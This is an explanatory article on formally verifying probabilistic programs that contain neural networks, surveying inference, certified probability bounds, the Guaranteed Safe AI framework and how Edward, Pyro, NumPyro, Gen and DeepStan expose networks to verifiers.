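# Neural networks inside probabilistic programs and what can still be verified

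## Probabilistic programs, neural networks and what verifying them means

Probabilistic programming means writing a statistical model as computer code. A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, and its author can fix some of its outputs to measured values. The language's software then works out which random choices could have led to those values, and how probable each is. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) adopts a definition that requires only two additions to an everyday programming language: an instruction that draws a value at random from a distribution, and one that conditions the program on an observation.

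Systems such as Edward, Pyro, NumPyro and Gen add neural networks to probabilistic programs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers (its weights) that a computer tunes to fit data. Networks let a program describe things that nobody can write down by hand, such as how the style of a handwritten digit turns into pixels, but they also make the program harder to read. Baudart, Hirzel and Mandel (2018) remark in *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* that the parameters of a deep network are just as opaque inside a probabilistic program as outside one. This makes it harder to prove things about the program, for instance that some dangerous outcome has less than a one-in-a-million chance. How much can still be proved depends a good deal on where the network sits in the program.

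### A program in five lines

```
def coin():
    bias = sample(Uniform(0, 1))
    for toss in [0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1]:
        observe(toss, Bernoulli(bias))
    return bias
```

This is a condensed version of a program that Baudart and colleagues write in three languages. It describes ten tosses of a possibly unfair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The `sample` line draws the coin's bias, which is its chance of landing heads. The `observe` line conditions the program on each recorded toss. A Bernoulli distribution describes a single toss with a given chance of heads.

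The bias is a latent variable: a random choice in the model that nobody observes. Its distribution before any data come in, here uniform between 0 and 1, is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the data for a given value of the bias *b*, which for two heads and eight tails is $b^2(1-b)^8$. The posterior is the distribution of the bias after the data, and Bayes' rule gives it:

$$p(b \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid b)\, p(b)}{\int p(\text{data} \mid b)\, p(b)\, db}$$

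For the coin, a known identity solves the integral. The posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 9, and its mean is 0.25. The posterior can be used to answer queries, such as how probable it is that the bias exceeds 0.7 (about 0.0006). Most safety questions are queries of this sort about more harmful events.

The coin is an unusually easy case. The integral runs over every possible setting of the latent variables, and there are usually far too many. Van de Meent and colleagues describe a program that generates Captchas, the distorted strings that websites ask visitors to type. The string is a latent variable and the image is the observation, and summing over the possible strings takes exponential time. Most systems therefore approximate the posterior, which causes much of the difficulty with verification.

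A trace is the record of all the random choices in one run. The coin program's trace holds a single number, but in other programs the length of the trace can vary from run to run. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) gives an example in which a lost pedestrian starts somewhere between 0 and 3 km from home and walks random distances of up to 1 km, in either direction, until they get there. A step counter with a typical error of 0.1 km then shows 1.1 km, and the task is to infer where they started. In one trace the pedestrian starts 0.3 km away, walks 0.2 km further off, turns round, and is home after 0.7 km more. The total is 0.9 km, two typical errors below the counter's figure, so this run gets only about a seventh of the weight of a run that matches the figure exactly. Other traces are much longer, and there is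 no limit on their length.

*Automated Variational Inference in Probabilistic Programming* (2013) gives the probability of a trace as the product of the probabilities of its choices, each conditional on the choices before it. Observations then reweight the traces. Answering a question about a program therefore means finding the total probability of the traces that have some property.

### Three places for a network

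A neural network can be part of the likelihood. Baudart and colleagues, for example, model images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and assume that each image is generated from a vector *z* of four latent numbers. A network called the decoder takes *z* and computes the probability that each of the 784 pixels is on. The rest of the program is as simple as the coin example. It draws *z*, calls the decoder and observes the image.

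A network can also be part of the prior, where it replaces a simple assumption about the latent variables with a distribution learned from data. In *Pyro*, for example, Bingham, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a Deep Markov Model on digitized music. The model has a hidden state at every time step, and a learned network, rather than a hand-specified rule, computes the distribution of the next state from the current one.

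The last place a network can appear is the guide, a second program that approximates the model's posterior or proposes values for its latent variables. In Pyro, the guide must take the same inputs as the model and contain a matching random draw for each of the model's latent variables. Bingham and colleagues place no other restrictions on it. A network in the guide typically takes an observation and returns a distribution over the latent variables that might have produced it. Because the same network serves every observation, it can be trained once and then give an approximate posterior for a new observation with little further computation. This is called amortized inference.

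The effect of a bad network depends on where it is placed. A network in the likelihood or the prior is part of the model, so if it is wrong, the program defines the wrong distribution, and even perfect inference will compute its answers from that distribution. A network in the guide doesn't change the model's distribution. A bad one can make the answers less accurate or slower to compute, but one can in principle still check them against the model.

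(Programmers can also make the weights of a network latent variables, with a prior and a posterior of their own. Baudart and colleagues do this for a digit classifier: they draw many networks from the approximate posterior and average their scores. This kind of network, a Bayesian neural network, still sits in the likelihood.)

The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, contains two of the three. It has a decoder in the likelihood and a second network, the encoder, in the guide, while its prior is usually a plain normal distribution. Training adjusts both networks together to push up a single quantity, the evidence lower bound, which is the right-hand side of this inequality:

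$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

$\theta$ stands for the decoder's weights and $\phi$ for the encoder's. The left side is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the image *x*, averaged over every possible *z*. That average is the same intractable integral as before. The expectation on the right measures how probable the decoder makes the original image, given values of *z* drawn from the encoder's distribution $q_\phi(z \mid x)$, so it rewards faithful reconstruction. The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. It penalises the encoder when its distribution differs from the prior $p(z)$.

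The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. The left side does not depend on $\phi$, so improving the encoder can only narrow the gap. Improving the decoder usually makes the data more probable under the model, but some of the gain in the bound can come from making the posterior easier to approximate. Deleting the encoder after training would not change the model's distribution over images.

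*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains that the lower-bound inequality is a theorem, which holds because the divergence in the gap cannot be negative. But software normally estimates the expectation from random draws of *z*, so the number it reports is an estimate of the bound and may not itself be a lower bound. A model can also give high probability to its training images while still giving too much to an unwanted image.

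### What a verifier has to show

A much smaller model is enough to pose the verification problem. It has one latent variable and two neurons:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad y = g(z), \qquad g(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

The latent variable *z* is standard normal, so it follows the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. *Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) writes the full autoencoder in almost the same form, with *z* standard normal and the image normally distributed around *g(z)*, so the toy example is a decoder with a single output and no pixel noise. If *y* should not exceed 1.5, the safety question is how large $P(y > 1.5)$ is.

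This example can be solved by hand. When *z* is below −1, both terms are zero and so is *y*. Between −1 and 0, *y* equals *z* + 1. Above 0, the two terms grow at the same rate and *y* stays at 1. So *y* never exceeds 1, and the probability is zero. Nobody can do this by hand for a network with a hundred thousand neurons, so the example is useful for seeing how close a general procedure gets to zero without that calculation. A procedure that bounds the two ReLU terms separately can fail to reach zero.

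Verifying such a program means producing a certified bound, which is a number *u* with a proof that $P(y > 1.5) \leq u$. The proof applies only to the model, so if the real quantity that *z* represents has fatter tails than a normal distribution, the theorem is still true but doesn't account for them.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the general version of this problem, in which a network's input is Gaussian and its output is safe if it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. The procedure divides the input space into boxes. For each box, the tool CROWN passes bounds on the input through the network's layers and tries to prove that every point in the box leads to a safe output, or that every point leads to an unsafe one. The probability of a box under a Gaussian distribution is easy to compute.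 The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the probability of the boxes that CROWN could not decide, plus that of any region the boxes don't cover. The procedure keeps splitting the most probable undecided box until the undecided boxes have little total probability.

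The procedure uses random samples to choose where to cut, but a misleading sample can only waste computing time. The interval contains the true probability whatever the samples were, because it is based on CROWN's proofs.

A sampling estimate instead runs the two-neuron program 10,000 times and counts how often *y* exceeds 1.5. The count will be zero, and the standard calculation then gives an upper limit of about 0.0003 on the probability, at 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method. If the true probability were above 0.0003, 10,000 runs would produce a count of zero less than one time in twenty. That limit is low enough for many purposes, but a limit of one in a billion at the same confidence takes about three billion runs with a count of zero. The calculation also needs independent draws from exactly the distribution in question.

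Such draws are easy to get when a program only runs forwards, but hard to get from a posterior. Van de Meent and colleagues justify answering queries by sampling with the law of large numbers, which describes the limit as the number of samples goes to infinity. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that step from one candidate trace to the next, has the same limitation. The chain will eventually settle into the right distribution, but, as Beutner and colleagues point out, nobody knows how long to run it. These asymptotic guarantees are a reason to prefer one algorithm to another, but they put no limit on the error of a finite run.

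The lost pedestrian shows that the worry is practical. Beutner and colleagues ran two standard inference methods on that program, importance sampling in a language called Anglican and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Pyro, and the two histograms of the starting point disagreed. A user who ran only one would have had no warning. Beutner and colleagues then applied their tool GuBPI, which replaces each random draw with intervals and computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the posterior. Pyro's output fell outside the bounds and was therefore wrong. Anglican's fell inside, which makes it plausible but does not prove it right. The bounds alone could not show whether Pyro's run was too short or its algorithm was unsuited to traces of unlimited length.

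GuBPI's guarantees require a lot of computation because the number of program paths it must consider grows exponentially. It also struggles with models that have many latent variables. The GuBPI paper recommends it mostly for testing implementations of inference algorithms, and for programs where a guaranteed answer is worth the extra computation. A decoder with 784 outputs would be far more demanding than the pedestrian example.

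### The parts of a safety argument

A bound on one probability belongs to a larger safety argument, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides into three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings. The paper ranks kinds of world model by how much safety each would give, and places a trained black-box simulator near the bottom. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the two-neuron example, the program is the world model, "*y* exceeds 1.5 with probability at most one in a million" could be the specification, and the box-cutting procedure of Li and colleagues could be the verifier.

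Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at Level 1. Probabilistic inference that converges only in the limit is at Level 6, a method that also quantifies its coverage after a finite time is at Level 8, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is at Level 9. They write that strong guarantees need Level 8 or higher, but their formal definition of a guaranteed safe system is looser and also accepts asymptotic guarantees. Only the stricter standard helps for a system that has to act after a finite amount of computation.

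The meaning of a proof also depends on the network's role, which the formula doesn't show. In the benchmarks of Li and colleagues, which include a controller for landing a rocket, the network is the system under test, so the proof is about the same network that would do the steering. In a variational autoencoder, the decoder is a model of the process that produces the images, and training has only made it resemble that process. The mathematics can be identical in the two cases, but a correct proof about the autoencoder may rest on a false description of that process, and nothing in the proof will show this.

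Researchers have drawn five different conclusions about where a network may sit if a program is to support a safety argument:

- The world model should contain no opaque parts, so that human experts can read and audit all of it.
- Networks belong in the guide, where they propose answers and a separate calculation on a readable model checks or corrects them.
- A network may stay in the model if somebody can prove limits on its output and carry those limits through the rest of the program.
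- Learned models are acceptable if they have a structure, such as that of probabilistic circuits, from which a computer can calculate the answers to probability queries exactly.
- A network may stay if it comes with a measure of its own uncertainty, which the safety argument can then take into account.

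## How Edward, Pyro, NumPyro and Gen put neural networks into programs

Whether anyone can act on one of these five positions depends partly on software, because the language determines how much of a network it exposes. Inference needs only the network's output for a given input and, usually, the gradient, which measures how the output changes when the weights or the input change slightly. A verifier such as CROWN needs the layers and weights themselves, so a language can be excellent for inference and still not expose what a verifier needs. Bingham and colleagues list four design principles for Pyro (expressive, scalable, flexible, minimal), and anything a verifier can use in a Pyro program is a by-product of those.

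### Edward: everything on one graph

*Deep Probabilistic Programming* (Tran, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) presented Edward, which runs on Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow. At the time, TensorFlow required programmers to define a whole computation as a graph before running any of it. The graph's nodes are operations, and its edges carry arrays of numbers. A random variable in Edward is an object on this graph, paired with an array that holds one sample from it. In the paper's coin model, fifty tosses share one unknown bias. Fetching the tosses makes TensorFlow run the graph, which draws a bias and then uses it to draw fifty zeros and ones.

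A neural network adds more nodes to the same graph. Edward's version of the variational autoencoder has a two-layer decoder and a two-layer encoder, each with 256 hidden units. The decoder's nodes lie between the node for *z* and the node for the image, so the graph shows the whole path from prior to pixels before the program runs. Tran and colleagues wanted this so that software could find pairs of distributions whose posterior has a known formula, as the coin's does, and solve that part exactly. They were still developing algorithms to do this in 2017.

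Edward has no separate blocks for the model and the guide. To start inference, the user passes one dictionary that pairs each latent variable with the variable approximating it, and another that contains the data. Both of the autoencoder's networks are in the same graph, and only the first dictionary shows which variables are approximations. This makes it easy to reuse a posterior inside another model, but it complicates a safety argument, which depends heavily on whether a bad network is in the model or the guide.

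The graph also makes control flow harder to write. Python's own `for` and `if` run before the graph exists, so the programmer has to express loops and branches as TensorFlow operations. Edward can still handle a recurrent network of unspecified length and programs in which a random draw decides whether one variable depends on another, but Bingham and colleagues class its control flow as static. By 2018 Edward had one main maintainer, who was already concentrating on a new version, according to Baudart and colleagues.

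### Edward2 and effect handlers

In Edward2, the new version, a probabilistic program is an ordinary Python function that returns samples. Edward2 kept TensorFlow's graph as an option and added an eager mode, which executes each operation as soon as Python reaches it (Tran, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018, *Simple, Distributed, and Accelerated Probabilistic Programming*).

Inference still needs the probability of a trace, which a function that returns samples doesn't supply. Edward2 obtains it by interception, wrapping the code that creates a random variable so that another function can step in just before the variable gets its value. The core of this takes ten lines of Python. One such function computes a model's log density. At each random variable, it looks up a value by name, uses it instead of a fresh draw, and adds its log probability to a running total. For the ten coin tosses and a bias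 of 0.25, the total is $\log 1 + 2\log 0.25 + 8\log 0.75 \approx -5.07$.

Moore and Gorinova (2018), in *Effect Handling for Composable Program Transformations in Edward2*, point out that programming-language theory already calls this effect handling. An effect is an operation whose meaning the program leaves open, and an effect handler is separate code that supplies the meaning. They compare a program performing an effect to a process that asks the operating system for a file and waits for an answer before continuing. In their example, a program prints the letters a, b and c, but the handler runs the rest of the program before printing each letter, so the output is c, b, a.

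In a probabilistic program, handlers define what `sample` does. One can draw a random value, another can substitute an observed one, and a third can record what happens. Nesting handlers combines their effects. For example, putting a handler that fixes the data inside one that adds up log probabilities turns a model into an unnormalised posterior. Edward2's interceptors are a restricted kind of handler that can only return a value and let the program continue, so they can't do the letter-reversing trick. The first version of Edward2 didn't support nested interceptors, but Moore and Gorinova extended it to do so.

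This design is convenient for inference but makes analysis harder, because an interceptor has access to the random variables and their distributions but not to the matrix multiplications between them. The Edward2 paper includes a small program that draws two normal variables, then calls one neural network if the first draw is positive and a different network if it isn't. The two networks' outputs can have different shapes. A record of a single run contains only one of the networks, so a bound proved on that network would cover only half of the program's probability.

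That program also has no usable density, because its output is noise transformed by a neural network, and there is generally no formula for how probable a given output is. Other Edward2 programs have usable densities but are slow to sample from. For example, the paper implements the Image Transformer, an image model, directly as a log-probability function, because the density of a finished image can be computed in parallel while a new image has to be drawn one step at a time. A verification method that needs densities therefore couldn't be used on the first program, and one that needs forward samples would be slow on the Image Transformer.

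### Pyro and the autoencoder line by line

Pyro uses PyTorch, a machine-learning library that runs operations immediately, and it relied on effect handlers from the start. Its handler library is called Poutine. Bingham and colleagues give a complete variational autoencoder in their paper, and this is a condensed version of it:

```
def model():
    z = sample("z", Normal(zeros(20), ones(20)))
    w, b = param("weight"), param("bias")
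    on = sigmoid(z @ w + b)
    return sample("x", Bernoulli(on))

def guide(image):
    module("encoder", encoder)
    mean, spread = encoder(image)
    return sample("z", Normal(mean, spread))

def conditioned(image):
    return condition(model, data={"x": image})()

svi = SVI(conditioned, guide, Adam({"lr": 0.001}), Trace_ELBO())
for batch in batches:
    svi.step(batch)
```

The model's first line draws twenty independent standard normal numbers and names them "z". The `param` line fetches the decoder's weights by name and registers them as numbers that training may change. For an image of 784 pixels, there are 15,680 weights and 784 offsets. The next line multiplies *z* by the weights, adds the offsets and applies the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This gives the probability that each pixel is on, and the last line draws the pixels. This decoder has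 a single layer, whereas the decoder and encoder in the paper's experiments each have two hidden layers.

In the guide, `module` calls `param` on every weight of the encoder. The encoder returns a mean and a spread for each latent number, and the guide draws *z* from the normal distribution they describe. The guide names this draw "z", as the model does. Only this shared name links the two draws, so a misspelt name would break the link.

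The function `conditioned` wraps the model in a handler that supplies a real image at "x" where the model would have drawn one. Each step of `SVI` (stochastic variational inference) runs the guide on a batch of images, records the *z* it drew, and reruns the model with that *z*. It then subtracts the guide's log probability from the model's to estimate the evidence lower bound, and Adam, a standard optimiser, adjusts both sets of weights to raise it. Longer Pyro programs also use `plate`, which marks the draws inside it as independent of one another given everything outside, so that Pyro can process them as one array.

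Pyro therefore tracks only two named random choices and a list of parameters. Everything between "z" and "x" is PyTorch arithmetic, which Pyro can run and differentiate without analyzing its structure. In one comparison, the bookkeeping added between two and three milliseconds to each training update. With 400 hidden units and ten latent variables, an update took 6.79 ms in Pyro and 3.82 ms in plain PyTorch. With 2,000 hidden units, the times were 10.14 ms and 7.65 ms.

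Pyro forbids guides from depending on values computed inside the model, so an analyst can study the guide as a separate program. Two older languages, WebPPL and Anglican, allow this dependence.

Python's control flow is a bigger obstacle. A Pyro model may contain any loop, branch or recursion, and whether a random variable exists can depend on an earlier draw. Böck and Cito (2026), in *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs with User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops*, analyse such programs without running them. One of their examples has three `sample` statements but defines four random variables, because the last statement names its variable "y" or "z" depending on a coin toss. They prove that the density of a program with *K* `sample` statements splits into *K* factors, even if loops create an unlimited number of variables, and they give a sound procedure for finding which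 variables each factor may depend on.

In *Optimising Density Computations in Probabilistic Programs via Automatic Loop Vectorisation*, Lim, Lim and colleagues (2025) prove that their faster method of running loops in Pyro-style programs computes the same density as running the iterations one by one. The method runs all iterations at once from guessed starting states, checks the guesses, and repeats until the results stop changing. In a hidden Markov model (a chain of hidden states, each with a noisy observation), ten steps need only two rounds because the values of the hidden states are inputs to the density calculation. The proof excludes general `while` loops. Across eight Pyro models, the method was 1.1 to 6 times as fast as an existing vectoriser.

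Both formal languages take functions such as addition as given, and a network could be one of those functions. These proofs then hold whatever the network computes. They can establish that the image depends on *z*, or that two ways of computing a density agree, but they don't limit how bright a pixel can get.

### NumPyro: the same program as a JAX expression

NumPyro keeps Pyro's modelling language but replaces PyTorch with JAX, another Google array library. JAX runs a Python function on placeholder inputs and records its array operations as a JAX expression, or jaxpr. *Handling JAX* (Ebresafe, Zheng et al., 2026) describes jaxpr as a typed language with no recursion and no functions passed as values. Its control flow is limited to conditionals, `while` loops, calls, and `scan`, which steps through an array while carrying a state along. This is close to ideal for a verifier, because every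 operation and array size is written out.

This requires pure functions, which alter nothing outside themselves. Ordinary random number generators break this rule because they update a hidden state at every call. JAX requires an explicit key instead, and the same key always gives the same numbers. *Composable Effects for Flexible and Accelerated Probabilistic Programming in NumPyro* (Phan, Pradhan and Jankowiak, 2019) describes a handler called `seed` that manages keys for the modeller, splitting the user's key to produce a fresh one at each `sample` statement.

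The No-U-Turn Sampler is a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that simulates a path through the space of latent variables and stops when the path starts to double back. The usual version is recursive, which JAX cannot compile, so Phan and colleagues rewrote it as a loop. To decide which earlier points to compare with step 11, for example, the loop writes 11 in binary as 1011 and clears the trailing ones from the right, one at a time, which gives 1010 and 1000, or steps 10 and 8. JAX can compile the whole sampler in this form, and the only gain is speed. On a small hidden Markov model, each step of the simulated path took 0.09 ms in NumPyro, against 0.53 ms in Stan and 30.51 ms in Pyro, which compiled only part of the calculation.

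NumPyro's handlers are Python code outside JAX, and they have already run by the time JAX produces an expression. This matters for analysis because the expression for a model's log density is a plain numerical function, with no `sample` statements to show where a random choice was made or which distribution it came from. The handlers also fail inside JAX's own loops, so NumPyro supplies a special `scan` that users must call in place of JAX's.

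Ebresafe and colleagues put effects and handlers into the JAX expression itself and then translate them away. One of their examples is a division function that raises an exception when the divisor is zero, with a handler that resumes with 0. After the translation, the handler is gone and the branch for a zero divisor returns 0. Loops are harder to translate. If an operation occurs inside a loop and its handler is outside, the rest of the program after the operation includes all the remaining iterations, and a naive translation would unroll the loop forever. Their method covers handlers that never resume and handlers that resume exactly once, as their last step, but not handlers that resume several times across a loop boundary.

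The proofs that the translation preserves a program's meaning were checked in Lean 4, a proof assistant. They cover a formal core of the expression language, but not the Python library or the compiler that turns expressions into machine code. The library is meant to make JAX programs easier to write, and one of its case studies is a small probabilistic language. An analyser that examined a program in that language before translation could find the random choices and the network's arithmetic in a single typed expression, which NumPyro's design does not allow.

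### Gen: the network behind an interface

Gen, a system in the Julia language, hides more. Its unit is the generative function, which is any piece of code that supports a fixed list of operations called the generative function interface. An inference algorithm uses only these operations, so it never has to know what is inside. With the coin program as the generative function, the main ones work like this:

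- `simulate` runs the program forwards and returns a trace, with a bias and ten tosses.
- `generate` takes fixed values for some choices and fills in the others. Given the ten observed tosses, it might draw a bias of 0.3. It also returns a weight, here $0.3^2 \times 0.7^8 \approx 0.0052$.
- `update` takes an existing trace and a change to it. If the bias moves from 0.3 to 0.25, the weight is the ratio of the new trace's probability to the old one's, about 1.21.
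- The gradient operations return the derivatives of the log probability with respect to chosen random choices, and add up the derivatives with respect to trainable parameters.

Gen returns the weights as logarithms. Markov chain Monte Carlo in Gen relies mainly on the `update` operation. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm proposes a change and, if the proposal is symmetric, accepts it with a probability equal to the weight, or always if the weight is above 1. It would always accept the move from 0.3 to 0.25.

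Add-on packages for PyTorch and TensorFlow let Gen wrap a neural network as a generative function that makes no random choices. A Gen model can call the network like any other function. `simulate` runs the network, `update` reruns it on a changed input, and the gradient operations call PyTorch or TensorFlow.

All of these operations concern one trace at a time. None takes a range of inputs and returns limits on the output, so an analyser restricted to the interface can test a network at as many points as it likes and will never have a proof about the points in between. It would have to go around the interface to the PyTorch or TensorFlow module. Somebody could presumably add such an operation and have the wrapper answer it by calling a tool like CROWN. (Neural probabilistic logic languages such as DeepProbLog use a narrower interface, in which the network supplies only a list of probabilities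 for discrete outcomes.)

The interface depends on correct weights, and in *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs*, Zaiser, Czenszak and colleagues (2026) report a case where Gen computed them incorrectly. Their running example sorts points on a plane into an unknown number of clusters. When one point moves to another cluster, most of the probability calculation stays the same, so a fast `update` should recompute only the part that changed, which takes intricate bookkeeping. On a simple model with two clusters, a bug in Gen's bookkeeping led to a wrong inference result. Zaiser and colleagues warn that such bugs can make inference fail silently.

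That example went wrong without a neural network. This is a concern for anyone who wants to check a network's proposals against a readable model, because the check consists of these weights. Zaiser and colleagues first compile the probabilistic program into a deterministic function that computes a trace's density, then derive a fast updating version of that function. They prove each step correct separately. Their prototype's running time scaled with the amount of data as well as Gen's or better.

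GenJAX implements Gen's approach in JAX, so inference algorithms compile to array code. Its variational inference component, genjax.vi, accompanies *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024). Networks in GenJAX are JAX functions, so a verifier could read them as JAX expressions, as it could in NumPyro.

### Stan with networks

Stan, a language widely used by statisticians and social scientists, did not originally include neural networks. Baudart, Burroni and colleagues (2018) added them in *Extending Stan for Deep Probabilistic Programming* by compiling Stan programs to Pyro. Their extension, DeepStan, lets users import PyTorch networks into a Stan program and write a guide.

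A Stan program can't always be translated line by line, because it computes a log density and doesn't have to describe how the data were generated. A line such as `z ~ beta(1, 1)` adds a term to the log density. The simplest translation turns this line into a `sample` statement when *z* is a latent variable and an `observe` statement when it is data. This fails when a variable has several such lines or none, both of which Stan allows. Of 502 official example models, 60.7% have at least one latent variable with no stated prior, and 16.3% alter the log density directly.

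DeepStan therefore draws every latent variable uniformly from its permitted range and turns every `~` line into an observation. For the coin, the translated program draws the bias uniformly between 0 and 1, then treats that value as an observation from a beta distribution. Baudart, Burroni and colleagues prove that this translation preserves the density of any Stan program.

The translated program is correct for inference, but it no longer simulates the model. Its `sample` lines are starting points with no statistical meaning. For an unbounded variable, they specify a constant density over the whole number line, which no computer can sample from. The method used in the two-neuron example, running the program forwards 10,000 times and counting failures, would therefore not estimate the model's failure probability here.

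### Getting a network to a verifier

The practical way to use a verifier with any of these systems is to extract the network from the program. ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, stores the operations as a graph together with the weights, and PyTorch can export many networks to it. Suppose we want to know how often the decoder in Pyro's autoencoder, with *z* drawn from its prior, gives a particular pixel more than a 90% probability of being on. The sigmoid function exceeds 0.9 when its input exceeds $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, so we need to find how often that input exceeds 2.2.

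The single-layer decoder from the Pyro paper does not require a verifier. The input to the sigmoid is a weighted sum of twenty standard normal variables plus an offset, so it is itself normal. If the offset is −3 and the pixel's weight vector has length 1.5, the threshold is 3.46 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is about 0.00026. With two hidden layers this formula no longer applies, and one could use something like the box-cutting procedure of Li and colleagues. But cutting each of the twenty latent axes once makes 1,048,576 boxes, so the procedure has to work without making most of those cuts.

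The ONNX file holds only the decoder, so whoever exports it has to tell the verifier separately that *z* is standard normal. If someone later changes the prior in the Pyro program, the proof applies only to the old model. The file also omits conditioning on data, so questions about the posterior need another method, such as GuBPI, which takes programs in its own language.

No tool appears to take a Pyro or NumPyro program containing a neural network and return a certified bound on the answer to a query without manual steps. Several of the necessary pieces have proofs, such as the translation from Stan and the vectorising of loops. These proofs show that a transformation preserves a program's density or that a dependency analysis is sound, but they don't bound any probabilities.

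Researchers still build on most of these systems. Lim and colleagues implemented their vectoriser for Pyro, and in 2026 Ebresafe and colleagues compared their library with NumPyro, while Zaiser and colleagues measured theirs against Gen. The original Edward is now mostly of historical interest. In all these systems, Monte Carlo inference converges only in the limit, and variational inference has no stated bound on its error. The last column of the table gives examples of what researchers have proved beyond that.

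| System | Control flow | What a network verifier could read | Example of a proved property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward | Static, through TensorFlow graph operations | The TensorFlow graph, with networks and random variables together | None in the Edward paper |
| Edward2 | Dynamic in eager mode, static in graph mode | The TensorFlow graph in graph mode; single recorded runs in eager mode | None in the Edward2 paper |
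| Pyro | Dynamic, with any Python loop or branch | The network alone, as an ONNX file | Vectorising a loop preserves the density (Lim and colleagues) |
| NumPyro | Static once compiled | A JAX expression for the network or the log density, without the `sample` statements | None in the NumPyro paper |
| Gen | Dynamic, with an optional static language | The PyTorch or TensorFlow module behind the wrapper | Fast density updates are correct, in a separate prototype (Zaiser and colleagues) |
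| GenJAX | Static once compiled | A JAX expression for the network | As for Gen |
| DeepStan | Loops and branches over a declared list of latent variables | The PyTorch network, as in Pyro | Translation from Stan preserves the density |

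## The view that a world model should contain no opaque parts

A proof that a controller keeps a power grid stable is only as reliable as the description of the grid it uses. On the strictest view of neural components, people must therefore be able to read the whole description and check it against what they know, which they can't do with a network of a million weights.

Dalrymple (2024) states this view most plainly in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He is also the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In his plan, an autonomous AI system operates only within limits that a "gatekeeper" has proved it will respect. The proof takes a mathematical model of the system's surroundings as ground truth, so teams of humans must audit that model, and it must be written in a language that humans understand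 and formal tools can process.

The demand applies only to the world model, not to the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a guarantee for a system that nobody can interpret, as long as the proof about it succeeds. On this view, a neural network may steer a rocket, but the model of how the rocket flies shouldn't be a neural network.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5, assuming that each kind has been built. The right-hand column below applies their definitions to an invented case, a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

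| Level | World model | The car at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data | A driving network trained on recorded journeys |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that generates video of what happens next |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature | A system that proposes many models of traffic and weights them |
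| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A program with explicit rules for braking, visibility and walking speed |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A braking model derived from the physics of tyres and roads |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | "The car never brakes and accelerates at once" |

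A sound abstraction is a simplified model that allows for everything the detailed physics could do. "The car stops within 30 to 45 metres" is sound if no combination of tyre, road and brake gives a distance outside that range. A sound abstraction can still be vague. Even a perfect knowledge of physics would leave gaps. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people have to infer such facts from data.

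Level 1 is too weak because many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in situations unlike their training data. Dalrymple and colleagues think a safety case should assume that such situations will arise, partly because powerful AI will itself change the world it acts in. A readable model can fail in the same situations, but a reader can find the line that sets walking speed to 1.4 metres per second and ask whether it covers a child on a scooter. With a black-box simulator, people can only compare its output with reality on a sample of cases, which is the kind of testing a world model was meant to improve on.

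*PatchWorld* (2026), from research on software agents, adds a practical objection to storing an environment's rules in a network's weights, because developers can't easily inspect the rules and each simulated step often requires a large model call.

### Getting readable models without writing them by hand

Engineers have long written world models by hand, for aircraft controllers, epidemics and particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high for an epidemic simulator, since few people would try to derive one from physics. They doubt that hand-writing can work for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or delicate ecosystems.

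Their main alternative is to have large language models write probabilistic programs. Because language models learn to code from human programmers, the programs should be readable by default. They would reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. The jobs Dalrymple lists for language models include extracting equations from scientific papers, reading physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, and discussing components of the world model with human experts in threads like those in a code review.

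(Another route is to train a network to estimate how probable each of many candidate theories is, given the data. The theories can still be readable, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring ones that survive translation into plain language and back.)

Language models can write probabilistic programs, but they make mistakes that are easy to miss. In *RefineStat*, Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025) had models of up to 8 billion weights write programs in PyMC, another Python-based probabilistic language. A typical error was `sigma=sigma**2` inside a normal distribution, which puts the variance where PyMC expects the standard deviation. The program runs, but a measurement error meant to be 3 units becomes 9.

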